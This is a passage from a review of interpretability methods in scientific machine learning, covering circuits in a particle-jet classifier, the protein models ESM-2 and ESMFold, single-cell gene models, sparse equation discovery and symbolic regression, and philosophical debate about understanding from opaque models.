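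Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used this explanation to repair the model. They used sparse autoencoders to find the direction that represented faint neutral particles at each of the three heads, then removed it from the weights that control attention. The model again accepted 78% of W-boson jets after the photon was added, though its response to physically meaningful changes fell to 78% of its original size.

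A successful repair doesn't by itself prove where a fault lies. Language-model agents also fixed the problem by editing the weights, and none of their edits acted mainly on the head that responded most strongly. Most added a detector for faint particles to an earlier layer and hid those particles from the rest of the network.

### What the jet circuit adds to attribution

Attribution scores could show which particles raised a jet's score, and data planing could test whether the task needs a quantity such as mass. Rai and Ganguly's study adds details from inside the network, showing which heads matter when removed, how early the class becomes decodable, and which particles the heads attend to. For example, L0H1 attends more to faint particles close together, while L1H0 and L1H3 attend more to heavy pairs.

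An attention pattern shows which particles a head draws on, but not what it calculates from them or how later layers use the result. Rai and Ganguly suggest that L0H1 summarises faint radiation so that the relays can compare the energetic particles with it, but they did not test that operation the way Wang and colleagues tested copying. One relay, L1H1, also doesn't fit the description, because its attention resembles L0H1's more than that of the other relays.

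### Retrained and larger networks

A circuit is more useful if it also appears in other networks. The hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits is essential to the field, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026). The earlier work on modular addition gives reason to doubt this hypothesis, because a network's design can affect the procedure it learns.

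Rai and Ganguly trained their network five times from different random seeds, and the same six heads ranked highest each time. This is surprising because the four heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. If the starting weights were independent, the chance that the strongest head in the first layer would occupy the same position in all five networks is 1 in 256. The runs may have shared their starting weights, which would make the agreement much weaker evidence that the circuit recurs. The researchers patched heads and trained probes in only one of the five networks, and they warn that larger networks may have richer circuits.

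All three sizes of OmniLearned have the same weakness to faint photons, with the same origin, but more heads contribute to it in the larger versions. Removing directions from a few heads left 11% of the unwanted response in the smallest version, 35% in the medium one and 58% in the largest.

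## How far have biological models been explained from the inside?

Input-output tests on one protein model suggested what it uses to predict which parts of a protein touch, and another team then traced part of that prediction through the model's layers. Other teams have run experiments inside networks that predict whole protein structures or gene activity.

### Proteins, contacts and ESM-2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a particular shape, bringing together residues that may be hundreds of positions apart in the sequence. Biologists say two residues are in contact when they end up close together.

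When two residues in a protein touch, a mutation in one may make the protein work poorly until a matching mutation changes the other. The two positions therefore tend to vary together across thousands of related proteins, which is called coevolution. Biologists can predict contacts by lining up the related sequences and fitting a linear model that estimates how strongly each pair of positions is coupled.

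ESM-2 is a protein language model, a transformer trained to fill in masked (hidden) amino acids in a sequence. It takes in one sequence at a time, without any related proteins. Even so, the contact head, a small predictor trained on its attention patterns, accurately identifies contacts between amino acids.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, considered three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts contacts. The model might have learned the physics of folding. It might recognise the protein's family and recall the contacts of the whole fold. Or it might recall contacts between pairs of short segments, whichever protein they occur in.

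The evidence counts against the idea that ESM-2 calculates folding from physics. Cells sometimes produce a version of a protein with a stretch missing, and one such version of myoglobin lacks two of its helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, gave the remaining residues almost the same shape as in the full protein, to within 0.81 Å. This left water-repelling residues exposed where the missing helices would normally cover them. The real shortened protein probably wouldn't hold that shape, although Zhang and colleagues had no experimental structures to confirm this. ESM-2 is also more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data, which shouldn't matter if it used physics.

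### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang and colleagues devised a test, the categorical Jacobian, to find out which residues ESM-2 treats as linked. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes.

1. Replace each residue in turn with each of the 20 amino acids. A protein of 300 residues gives 6,000 altered sequences.
2. For each altered sequence, record how ESM-2's scores for all 20 amino acids change at all 300 positions. This gives a table of 6,000 by 6,000 numbers.
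3. For each pair of positions, combine the 400 relevant numbers into one by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. Then correct for positions that respond strongly to everything.

The test is called "categorical" because it swaps whole amino acids. The very small input changes that a gradient measures hardly affected ESM-2's output and gave worse contact maps.

The researchers applied the test to 1,431 proteins and took the highest-scoring pairs of residues that were more than 24 positions apart. On average, 80% of these pairs were real contacts, compared with 67% for a linear coevolution model and 87% for the contact head. When applied to the linear model, the test returns exactly that model's couplings. The values it returns for ESM-2 correlate with those couplings, so ESM-2's outputs depend on pairs of residues in much the same way as a coevolution model's do.

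This is a functional explanation, because the categorical Jacobian uses only inputs and outputs.

### Revealing a protein piece by piece

A second experiment tested whether ESM-2 needs to recognise the whole fold to predict contacts. Zhang and colleagues masked all of a protein except two segments of 11 residues that touch each other. They then revealed more residues, either next to the segments or at random positions, and checked when the contact head predicted the contacts again. If ESM-2 recalled whole folds, random residues should help about as much as neighbouring ones.

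Neighbouring residues helped two and a half to three times as much. For segments more than 100 residues apart, revealing 30 residues on the outer side of each segment restored the contacts in half the cases. The contacts often returned suddenly. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, the contacts between two helices were absent with 13 extra residues on each side and fully restored with 14.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of local motifs (short sequence patterns). They estimate that storing a coupling for every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers, far more than ESM-2 has. Storing only the couplings for likely contacts would take about 4 billion, close to the size beyond which larger versions of ESM-2 improve little. The estimate shows only that ESM-2 could hold the smaller set. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge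 that a long enough stretch of neighbouring residues might let the model recognise the whole protein.

### Two proteins from the inside

A sudden jump is useful for activation patching because it provides two nearly identical inputs with very different outputs. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) used such jumps to study a smaller version of ESM-2, for which sparse autoencoders already existed. They picked two proteins that showed the jump in this version too. Contact recovery is the total probability that the model assigns to contacts between the two segments, divided by the same total for the unmasked protein. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raised contact recovery from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme that acts on DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

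The unit of analysis is a "latent–token pair", which is one dictionary entry at one residue. Each protein has over ten million pairs, so the researchers estimated their effects from gradients instead of patching each one. They kept the pairs with the largest effects, set all the others to their values from the low-recovery run, and added more pairs until recovery reached 70% of its higher value. MetXA needed 2,401 pairs, or 0.022% of the total, and TOP2 needed 1,801, or 0.015%.

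These percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are. The autoencoders allow at most 64 of their 4,096 entries to be active at any residue, so over 98% of the pairs are zero in any run. The circuits make up about 1.4% and 1% of the pairs that can be active at once.

Thousands of pairs are too many to inspect by hand, so Nainani and colleagues also looked for the smallest sufficient set in one layer at a time. They labelled those pairs by checking which proteins activated each entry most. In layer 4 they found motif detectors, which respond to short sequence patterns. In later layers they found domain detectors, which respond to proteins containing a particular domain, a section found in many proteins.

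| Protein and layer | Pairs needed | Pairs with a label | Recovery from the unreconstructed part alone | Share of the dictionary's effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 4 | 30 | 10 | 0.03 | 35% |
| MetXA, layer 8 | 11 | 5 | 0.26 | 47% |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 38% |
| TOP2, layer 4 | 29 | 13 | 0.33 | 19% |
| TOP2, layer 8 | not analysed | not analysed | 0.59 | not analysed |
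| TOP2, layer 12 | 18 | 5 | 0.10 | 31% |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 25 | 6 | 0.11 | 16% |

Layer 4 of MetXA shows how to read the last column. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct gives a recovery of 0.03 by itself, so the dictionary entries have to supply the other 0.37 to reach the threshold of 0.40. Removing the ten labelled pairs lowers recovery by 0.13, which is 35% of that 0.37 but only 23% of the full recovery of 0.58. In the other layers, the share of full recovery is between 6% and 18%. Removal may understate what the labelled pairs do if other pairs compensate for them, but most of the computation in each layer is still unexplained.

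In layer 8 of TOP2, the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct gives a recovery of 0.59 on its own. Nainani and colleagues round this to 0.6 and count it as passing the threshold, so the dictionary's features weren't needed to reach it. The information that carries the prediction through that layer is largely outside the dictionary.

### From motifs to domains

Nainani and colleagues propose that the motif detectors gate the domain detectors. To test this, they used path patching to measure how much each motif entry affects recovery through each later domain entry. Nearly all the domain detectors depended on at least one motif detector, directly or through another domain detector. But few of the strongest connections join two labelled entries (28 of 316 in MetXA and 39 of 244 in TOP2).

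The motifs are also simple. One detector is active two residues before an isoleucine, whatever comes in between, and another is active one residue after a phenylalanine. Zhang and colleagues had found that ESM-2 often needs dozens of neighbouring residues, so these detectors are at most components of the motifs in the masking experiment.

Zhang and colleagues favoured the explanation that ESM-2 recalls pairs of segments rather than recognising whole protein families, but the circuit also includes domain detectors, which are entries that identify families. Both explanations could be right if ESM-2 recognises a family from a few local segments, which the masking experiment did not rule out. In MetXA, however, most of the labelled domain entries respond to families other than MetXA's own, and removing those entries did more damage than removing the one for its own family. Nainani and colleagues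 suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The entries may instead represent some local shape that several families share, in which case the labels are wrong.

The labels stop at layer 12 of the network's 33 layers for MetXA and at layer 16 for TOP2. Even if an early layer identifies a protein as a member of MetXA's family, later layers must still determine that one particular residue touches another, and nobody has explained how they do this. The route from motifs to domains may also not be typical, since only two proteins were studied and both were chosen because they showed the jump.

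### Helices and hairpins in folding models

ESMFold passes ESM-2's activations through a stack of 48 blocks called the "folding trunk", and a final module turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates. The trunk keeps a sequence vector for each residue and a pair vector for each pair of residues. Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, have similar trunks but also use alignments of related sequences.

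*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied how these three trunks arrive at one of two local shapes: a helix, in which the chain coils like a spring, or a hairpin, in which two nearly straight strands lie side by side, joined by a short turn. The researchers copied the vectors of a hairpin from a donor protein into a helical region of a target protein, or the other way round. When they replaced both kinds of vector in all 48 blocks, the target took on the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 experiments.

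They then took the cases that had worked and replaced one kind of vector in a single block. The table gives the success rate for the best block in each range.

| Model | Sequence vectors, first 12 blocks | Sequence vectors, last 12 blocks | Pair vectors, first 12 blocks | Pair vectors, last 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 40% | 0% | 0.2% | 25% |
| OpenFold | 40% | 0% | 0.2% | 34% |
| Boltz-1 | 9% | 0% | 30% | 35% |

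In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence vectors matter early and the pair vectors matter late. Boltz-1 fits this description less well because its pair vectors are effective from block 3 to block 47, almost the entire network. Its early stage is also partly a design choice, since its engineers let the sequence vectors write to the pair vectors only in the first few blocks.

Lu and colleagues explain the timing by tracing how information moves from the sequence vectors to the pair vectors. After they replaced the sequence vectors in ESMFold's first block, the pair vectors came to resemble the donor's within about ten blocks, but not when they blocked the pathway from sequence vectors to pair vectors during those blocks. For every pair of residues, this pathway multiplies and subtracts numbers derived from the two residues' vectors. If one of those numbers were charge, written as +1 or −1, the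 product would be −1 for opposite charges and +1 for like charges. The pathway could therefore easily represent whether two residues attract, although the experiments don't show that the trained network uses it this way.

### Charge, distance and long-range contacts

Lu and colleagues tested whether charge affects the predicted shape. They found a "charge direction" by subtracting the average sequence vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. They added this direction to one of two neighbouring helices and subtracted it from the other, without changing the amino acids. In the best range of blocks, this produced hairpins in 20% of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1. Random directions of matching size typically produced them in 0.2% or fewer.

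The effect also depended on the sign and size of the change. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å apart, and stronger changes moved them further. This is good evidence that the trunks use charge or something closely correlated with it. But attempts to produce a hairpin by changing the charge failed in at least 80% of cases, so charge is not the only thing that matters. Water repellence, or something like it, also matters. When the researchers swapped the signals for the water-repelling and water-attracting sides of a helix in ESMFold, the share of the originally water-repelling side exposed to water rose from 23% to 66%.

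In the later blocks, a linear probe can estimate the distance between two residues from their pair vector with an R² of about 0.9. Moving the pair vectors along the probe's direction changes the predicted distances and produces hairpins in 16% to 18% of cases.

Another experiment tested residues much further apart in the sequence, typically by 132 positions. Copying pair vectors from a donor in which two segments touch created the intended contact in 46% of cases in ESMFold, 52% in OpenFold and 73% in Boltz-1. Random changes of the same size did so in 6% to 9% of cases and tended to shrink the whole protein. Copying from donors whose segments don't touch never created the contact. These controls make it unlikely that patching simply squeezes the structure together, though some of the altered structures had broken chains or overlapping atoms.

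Patching can also locate an error. For one protein, ESMFold predicts the right fold and OpenFold predicts the wrong one. Copying ESMFold's vectors into OpenFold at block 28 or later gave almost exactly the right distances, but copying them at block 24 or earlier barely helped, because OpenFold's middle blocks overwrite the correct answer.

These experiments explain how information is routed through the trunks better than Nainani and colleagues could explain it for ESM-2. They show that chemical properties enter the pair vectors early and that usable distances are there later. The step in between, in which the network turns the properties of hundreds of residues into a consistent set of distances, most deserves to be called folding, and it remains unexplained.

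### A dictionary for ESMFold

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, searched ESMFold's trunk more broadly. They trained sparse autoencoders on pair vectors and sequence vectors at five blocks, then used a language model to label more than 8,000 entries. Of the entries they could classify as describing either geometry or sequence, geometry accounted for 91% of those from pair vectors and 57% of those from sequence vectors.

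They also measured what the trunk adds to ESM-2. A probe on ESM-2's final layer predicted whether two residues touch with an AUC of 0.636, and adding the trunk's dictionary entries raised this to 0.954. The entries barely improved predictions of single-residue properties, such as whether a residue is buried inside the protein. ESM-2 does contain information about contacts, since Zhang and colleagues recovered them from its outputs. But a simple probe can't read them well from the vectors that ESMFold's trunk receives, so the trunk has to work them out again.

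Liu and colleagues then used Integrated Gradients to estimate which earlier entries drive which later ones. They report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these connections. They count a connection as supported if its two labels match according to a fixed table of keywords. For example, the table links leucine to words such as "buried" and "helix", so a connection from a leucine entry to one labelled "buried contact" counts as supported. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation they explained.

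The table is permissive in places. It links the category "contact" to all four specific kinds of pair geometry, so any connection between a contact entry and a classified pair entry passes automatically. The table is also incomplete, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of the rejections to its gaps. We can't tell whether 73% is high without knowing how often randomly chosen pairs of labels would match.

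Their ablations are better evidence. For sequence vectors, removing an earlier entry changed the later entry 1.42 times as much as a matched control did. For pair vectors, it changed the later entry 1.64 times as much. The connections are therefore real on average, but the effects are modest. For sequence vectors, the control had at least as large an effect in 38% of cases.

### Circuits in single-cell models

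A circuit can misrepresent nature even if the model really uses it. Biologists can check this directly for models of gene activity by turning a gene down in living cells and seeing which others respond. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Their users hope to extract gene regulation from them, or which genes control which others. But the models may have learned only co-expression, or which genes tend to be active in the same cells. Two genes can be co-expressed because a third controls both, even if neither controls the other.

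Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used Geneformer's attention between pairs of genes to predict which genes would change when another gene was turned down. The AUC was 0.704, against 0.703 for ordinary correlation. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies gave 0.881, even though that ranking ignores which gene was turned down. Removing the 50 attention heads that best matched known regulation hardly changed attention's AUC (0.701), while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly more (0.697). In a retinal cell line, attention beat correlation, 0.748 to 0.658, but variability alone did better than either.

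Attention patterns are only part of a network, so gene regulation might be represented elsewhere. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that about half of Geneformer's dictionary entries matched known biological processes or interactions. Experimenters turned down 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off, but the model's entries responded in a way specific to a factor's known targets in only 3 cases. Dictionaries trained on more tissues raised this to 5.

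In a third study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov removed entries one at a time, measured the effect on all later entries, and found 96,892 connections in the two models. When both connected entries had annotations, they shared at least one in 53% to 69% of cases, depending on the setup. Like ESMFold's 73%, this range is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some of these entries share more than a hundred annotations. In experiments that reduced gene activity, the connections matched the direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the circuits reflect co-expression.

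One of the circuits shows the risk of interpreting connections in a model as biological mechanisms. It runs from a DNA damage entry in Geneformer's first layer, through another in the middle, to a late entry for the step at which cells prepare to divide. Kendiukhov compares this to how real cells detect damage and stop dividing. But removing the damage entry weakens the division entry, so in the model the damage entry strengthens the division entry, whereas in a cell damage holds division back. Co-expression would easily explain the model's behavior if dividing cells use both sets of genes. The circuit doesn't establish Kendiukhov's comparison, though the comparison isn't clearly wrong, because the annotation for the division step may also cover genes that restrain it.

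### Do any of these circuits show how proteins fold?

Proteins fold because forces act on their atoms, and folding uses no information about a protein's evolutionary relatives. ESM-2, however, predicts contacts largely from what evolution has preserved in those relatives. Its motif and domain detectors are therefore part of a different process from folding, even when the predicted contacts are right. Nainani and colleagues state that their work does not address biochemical mechanism.

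The blocks of a folding trunk are steps in a calculation, not moments in time. They are easier to mistake for stages of real folding because chemistry comes before geometry in them, as one might imagine it does in nature. If distances become readable by block 20, that doesn't show whether a real protein forms its helices before its hairpins. Testing that would require comparing the blocks with measurements of partly folded proteins, which Lu and colleagues did not do.

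The charge experiments agree with real chemistry, in which opposite charges on facing strands can stabilise a hairpin. Lu and colleagues chose the test because biochemists already knew this. But a network could also have learned the pattern from known structures, where opposite charges often face each other, without representing any force. Boltz-1 responded to charge here but still placed ATP in binding pockets that mutations had ruined, so sensitivity to charge in one setting doesn't guarantee physical behaviour in another.

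Lu and colleagues also found that the three trunks represent pairs of residues in similar ways. After a linear conversion, vectors from one trunk work in another, though less well than that trunk's own vectors. This suggests that the description of the trunks applies to more than one network. It is weaker evidence about proteins themselves, because the models have related designs and all learned from known protein structures, so they could share the same shortcuts.

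Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, and cite the single-cell results as a warning. Interpretation can still suggest what to measure. For example, the influenza protein haemagglutinin changes shape in acid, and a histidine residue affects when this happens. Lu and colleagues propose changing such chemical signals inside a folding model, then comparing the predicted shapes with measured shapes and with the effects of real mutations. If the predictions held for mutations nobody had yet made, the model would have helped to discover something about the protein, and the laboratory result would be the evidence.

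## Do short equations and readable architectures supply the mechanism?

Scientists can avoid deciphering a trained network by using a model they can read from the start, such as a short equation. Anyone can work through every step of a short equation by hand, but the equation may not explain the phenomenon.

### Equations with few terms

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). This method looks for differential equations, which give the rate of change of each quantity from the current values of all the quantities. "Sparse" means the equations have few terms.

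1. Record the quantities over time and calculate how fast each one is changing.
2. Draw up a library of candidate terms, such as x, y, x² and xy.
3. Use regression to fit each rate of change as a weighted sum of all the terms.
4. Set every weight below a chosen cutoff to zero, refit the rest, and repeat until the list of terms stops changing.

Instead of a cutoff, researchers can add a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which also pushes most of them to zero.

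Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

- rate of change of x = 10(y − x)
- rate of change of y = x(28 − z) − y
- rate of change of z = xy − (8/3)z

SINDy's library contained a constant and every product of x, y and z up to fifth order. That makes 56 terms, or 168 weights across the three equations. Only seven of these weights should be non-zero. SINDy found the right terms, with weights within 0.03% of the true values.

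A harder test used simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which leaves a regular trail of vortices. Brunton and colleagues summarised the flow with three numbers. The numbers x and y follow the oscillation, and z follows a shift in the average flow. SINDy correctly found terms such as xz when the data included flow that hadn't yet settled into its regular pattern. Without those data, it returned the wrong equations, with terms such as x(x² + y²), even though it prefers equations with few terms. In the settled flow, z is almost equal to x² + y², so xz and x(x² + y²) have almost the same value, and no amount of data from settled flow would distinguish them.

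Different equations can produce indistinguishable data over a limited time, especially if the measurements are noisy or incomplete. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central problem for the field. SINDy also can't find a term that is missing from its library of candidate terms. Most tests use data simulated from known equations, so they mainly show that a method can rediscover a law under good conditions.

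Even shortness is hard to define. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) points out that equivalent equations can get different simplicity scores. For example, x(y + z) has one term and xy + xz has two.

### Recovering gravity from a network

Symbolic regression builds formulas from variables, numbers and operations such as addition and division, so it doesn't need a fixed library. It alters the promising formulas and favours those that fit the data well for their length. The search is slow, so researchers sometimes train a neural network on the data first and then look for a formula that matches part of the network, which is a form of distillation.

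In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used distillation to recover the law of gravity from 30 years of positions and velocities for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They gave each body an adjustable number and designed the model to calculate accelerations.

1. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small neural network takes in their separation and their two numbers, and outputs a vector.
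2. The program applies this vector to one body and its exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires of forces.
3. It adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides by the body's number. By Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the number plays the part of a mass.

After training, the researchers ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the small network's output. The search tried over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravity. The masses the model had learned were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

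This is an impressive result on real data, but the design supplied much of the physics. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that it depended on building in Newton's second and third laws and on assuming that physics is the same in every direction. The transformer that failed to learn Newton's law from orbits had none of these assumptions built in. Because of the design, the researchers also knew where in the network to look for a force. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) explains that the part of such a network that handles pairs of objects corresponds to force, and the part that adds up the results corresponds to the way forces combine.

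The same approach has produced at least one previously unknown formula. Wetzel and colleagues describe the formula, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

### Does the formula describe the network?

In the study by Lemos and colleagues, Newton's law roughly describes what one component of the neural network outputs, but not how that component's layers calculate it. The researchers describe it as the force law "implicitly learned by the neural network", but it predicted orbits more accurately than the network did, so the two can't be the same function.

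An equation can match a network's outputs exactly on the available data without showing how the network computes them. For example, symbolic regression on the four-unit multiplying network would probably give xy if it used only small inputs. That equation doesn't show that the network uses squares internally or that it fails on large inputs.

A network may not store the quantities that appear in the formula. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network trained on gravity appeared to store weighted sums of distance (r) and velocity (v) rather than each one separately. Such sums can work just as well, since r and v can both be calculated from, for example, r + v and r − v. But a researcher looking for a single unit that represents distance would not find one.

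The formula gives only an approximate, functional explanation of the network, but scientists who replace the network with the formula know how their new model works.

### A bending beam and a test score

Rowan and Doostan raise a different objection, which applies even when the equation is the whole model. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that a short equation shows how an output depends on an input but not why. They imagine an experiment on a beam fixed at one end. A force F pushes on the free end and moves it by a distance u, and regression gives

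u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. The slope of u is λ₁ − 2λ₂F, so u stops rising at F = λ₁/(2λ₂) and then falls. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the turning point is at F = 10, where u is also 10. At F = 12, u is 9.6, and at F = 20 it is zero.

An engineer would rely on knowledge of beams to interpret the equation. They would know that pushing a beam harder doesn't straighten it, and would conclude that the equation fails at large forces. They could also explain λ₁F as the ordinary elastic response and −λ₂F² as the effect of the beam stiffening as its shape changes.

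Now suppose that F is the number of hours a student spends studying for a test, and u is the student's score relative to the average. The equation and its turning point are the same, but it is no longer clear what either term stands for, or whether the fall in scores after 10 hours is a mistake. The equation fits several explanations: long hours might exhaust students, weaker students might study longest, or the researchers might have had no data beyond 10 hours.

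Rowan and Doostan found that researchers often overlook this distinction. All 16 papers they classified treated sparsity as at least part of what makes an equation interpretable, but only two also required an understanding of the physical mechanism.

### Can a discovery be both new and interpretable?

Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model derived that way. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. Engineers, for example, might start from conservation of mass, momentum and energy.

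Rowan and Doostan's definition of interpretability does not depend on an equation's length. One of their examples is a long formula, full of logarithms and exponentials, for the energy stored in a stretched material. They count it as interpretable because engineers know what the energy does in the wider theory, and Rowan and Doostan would say the same if an ordinary neural network calculated it. So their definition concerns the mechanism of the phenomenon and leaves open how the model computes its answer. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls understanding a model's structure "interpretability" and connecting it to existing scientific knowledge "explainability". Rowan and Doostan's "interpretability" is closer to this "explainability".

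Because of this definition, they doubt that a discovery can be both new and interpretable. Nobody can derive a new basic principle from anything more basic. A smaller discovery, such as an unfamiliar term in an equation for how a chemical spreads through a fluid, also has no known derivation when it first appears. Newton derived Kepler's short laws of planetary motion about 70 years after Kepler published them.

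This doubt is convincing for basic principles but weaker for everything else, because an equation can be new and still follow from principles that scientists already accept, so someone may soon derive it. Rowan and Doostan allow for this, and think sparse equations are valuable partly because a later derivation is more likely to arrive at a short equation than at a neural network. Some short formulas have gone a long time without a derivation. Gambhir and colleagues mention the standard formulas for how density varies within a halo of dark matter, which cosmologists use widely although nobody can explain their exact shape.

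### Building physics into a network

Scientists can also keep a neural network but design it around known physics. Meskhidze's *Beyond Classification and Prediction* distinguishes two ways to do this. Developers can penalize the network during training for predictions that violate a physical law, or they can build the law into the architecture.

A network's architecture can guarantee that it obeys a physical law, while a penalty only encourages it to. In Lemos and colleagues' model, the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite whatever the weights are, because the program calculates one force and reverses it to get the other. Researchers can impose similar constraints on sparse equations. According to *Explainable AI* (2026), requiring the equations for an incompressible fluid to conserve energy lets researchers guarantee that the model stays stable.

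Meskhidze argues that only the architectural approach makes a network more interpretable and compares two cases. In one, researchers used penalties to train a network on simulations of the shock at the edge of the solar system, where the solar wind suddenly slows. They had trouble balancing the penalties and couldn't tell how the network was using the physics. In the other, researchers modelled the gravity around asteroids and repeatedly redesigned their network, eventually combining it with a standard gravity model.

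The contrast is less clear than Meskhidze suggests. The asteroid network was also trained with a penalty, in its case for accelerations that didn't match the slope of the gravitational potential, and some of the redesign was meant to make training more reliable. The changes may justify more confidence that the network respects the physics, but Meskhidze reports no experiments on its internal steps.

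Another design confines the network to the part of an equation that scientists don't know. Stochastic Lifestyle's *Scientific Machine Learning*, a blog post by one of the method's developers, gives a predator-prey example. The developers fixed the terms for prey growth and predator deaths, and let networks learn the effect of predators eating prey. SINDy then identified the missing terms as multiples of xy, the product of the two populations. The resulting equations correctly predicted later cycles from a short stretch of data. But a reader who changed one starting population from 0.1 to 10 found that the SINDy step failed, and the developer replied that this step was the "most finicky".

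In all these designs, the readable parts are mostly the ones that scientists already understood. Whatever the network learns for itself still needs explaining.

### The cost in accuracy

Gambhir and colleagues argue that readable models must be less flexible, since a simple form can fit fewer patterns. They present this as a general trade-off but don't measure it. The measured results vary. Brunton and colleagues could fit the cylinder flow almost perfectly by allowing more terms, so sparsity reduced their model's accuracy somewhat. For the solar system, the short formula was more accurate than the network. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) found that deep networks performed only modestly better than interpretable models.

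How much a model loses by being limited to a short equation or a readable architecture probably depends on whether what it models has a short description. Gravity has one, but nobody has found one for how a protein's sequence determines its shape, and there may not be one.

### Mechanistic World Models

In July 2026, Posner and colleagues proposed a more ambitious, three-part design called Mechanistic World Models. They argue that researchers can't rely on extracting mechanisms from a network trained only to predict, because it may never have learned any. They therefore want training to reward a model for organising what it learns into reusable mechanisms.

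- **Variables** describe the state of a system. Each has a learned type, comparable to position or mass.
- **Mechanisms** are functions that accept particular types of variable. A gravity mechanism might take two masses and a distance and return a force.
- **Structure** specifies which mechanisms apply to which variables in a given system. The same gravity mechanism could apply to the Earth and the Moon, or to Jupiter and one of its moons.

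Training a Mechanistic World Model would minimise the sum of the prediction error, a penalty for complicated variables and mechanisms, and a term that encourages reuse of mechanisms across systems. SINDy also balances accuracy against complexity, but scientists must choose its variables, and it usually fits one set of equations to one system. A Mechanistic World Model would have to find the variables itself and share mechanisms between systems.

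Posner and colleagues report no experiments and say that no existing method implements the whole design they propose. They compare ten earlier methods on six criteria, and none meets more than four. They mark their own proposal as meeting all six, but these marks reflect aims rather than results.

Some of the parts exist in limited forms. COMET learns a library of mechanisms and selects which one applies to each object, but it handles only interactions between pairs of objects and doesn't yet scale up. DreamCoder and PoE-World represent mechanisms as short computer programs, but have worked only on symbolic problems or game-like environments. Attention with few connections looks more scalable, since researchers have used it to produce simpler internal circuits in models with up to seven billion parameters.

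Posner and colleagues concede that larger predictive models might develop the same properties without a special design.

If someone did build a Mechanistic World Model, its steps should be much easier to read than those of an ordinary network. They could still differ from the steps in nature, as SINDy's equations for the settled cylinder flow did. Posner and colleagues want their models to propose experiments that would distinguish competing explanations, but they describe this ability as largely unexplored.

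## Does science need to know how its models work?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can help scientists understand nature if nobody can follow its internal steps, partly because they disagree about what "understanding" means. How much scientists need to know about a model also depends on what they use it for. A forecaster who needs tomorrow's temperature can manage with less knowledge of a network than a chemist who wants to know why a drug binds.

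### Sullivan on link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits understanding more than opacity does.

Sullivan's first example is a model that is easy to follow. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether people's preferences about their neighbours could segregate a city even without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. Repeating this produces a segregated board. At first the model showed only how segregation could arise. It began to explain real segregation about 20 years later, when a researcher found some evidence that such preferences affect where people live.

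Many details of how the model runs, such as whether it uses coins or software, don't matter to this explanation. Sullivan accepts that people can learn little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, but thinks they know more than that about deep networks. They know how training works, and they can use saliency maps to check roughly what a network relies on.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

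| Network | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon | What it can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma in photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer | Why a doctor should take a sample of a mole |
| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical problems from health records | Partial | How it is possible to predict many diseases from records, but not why a patient falls ill |
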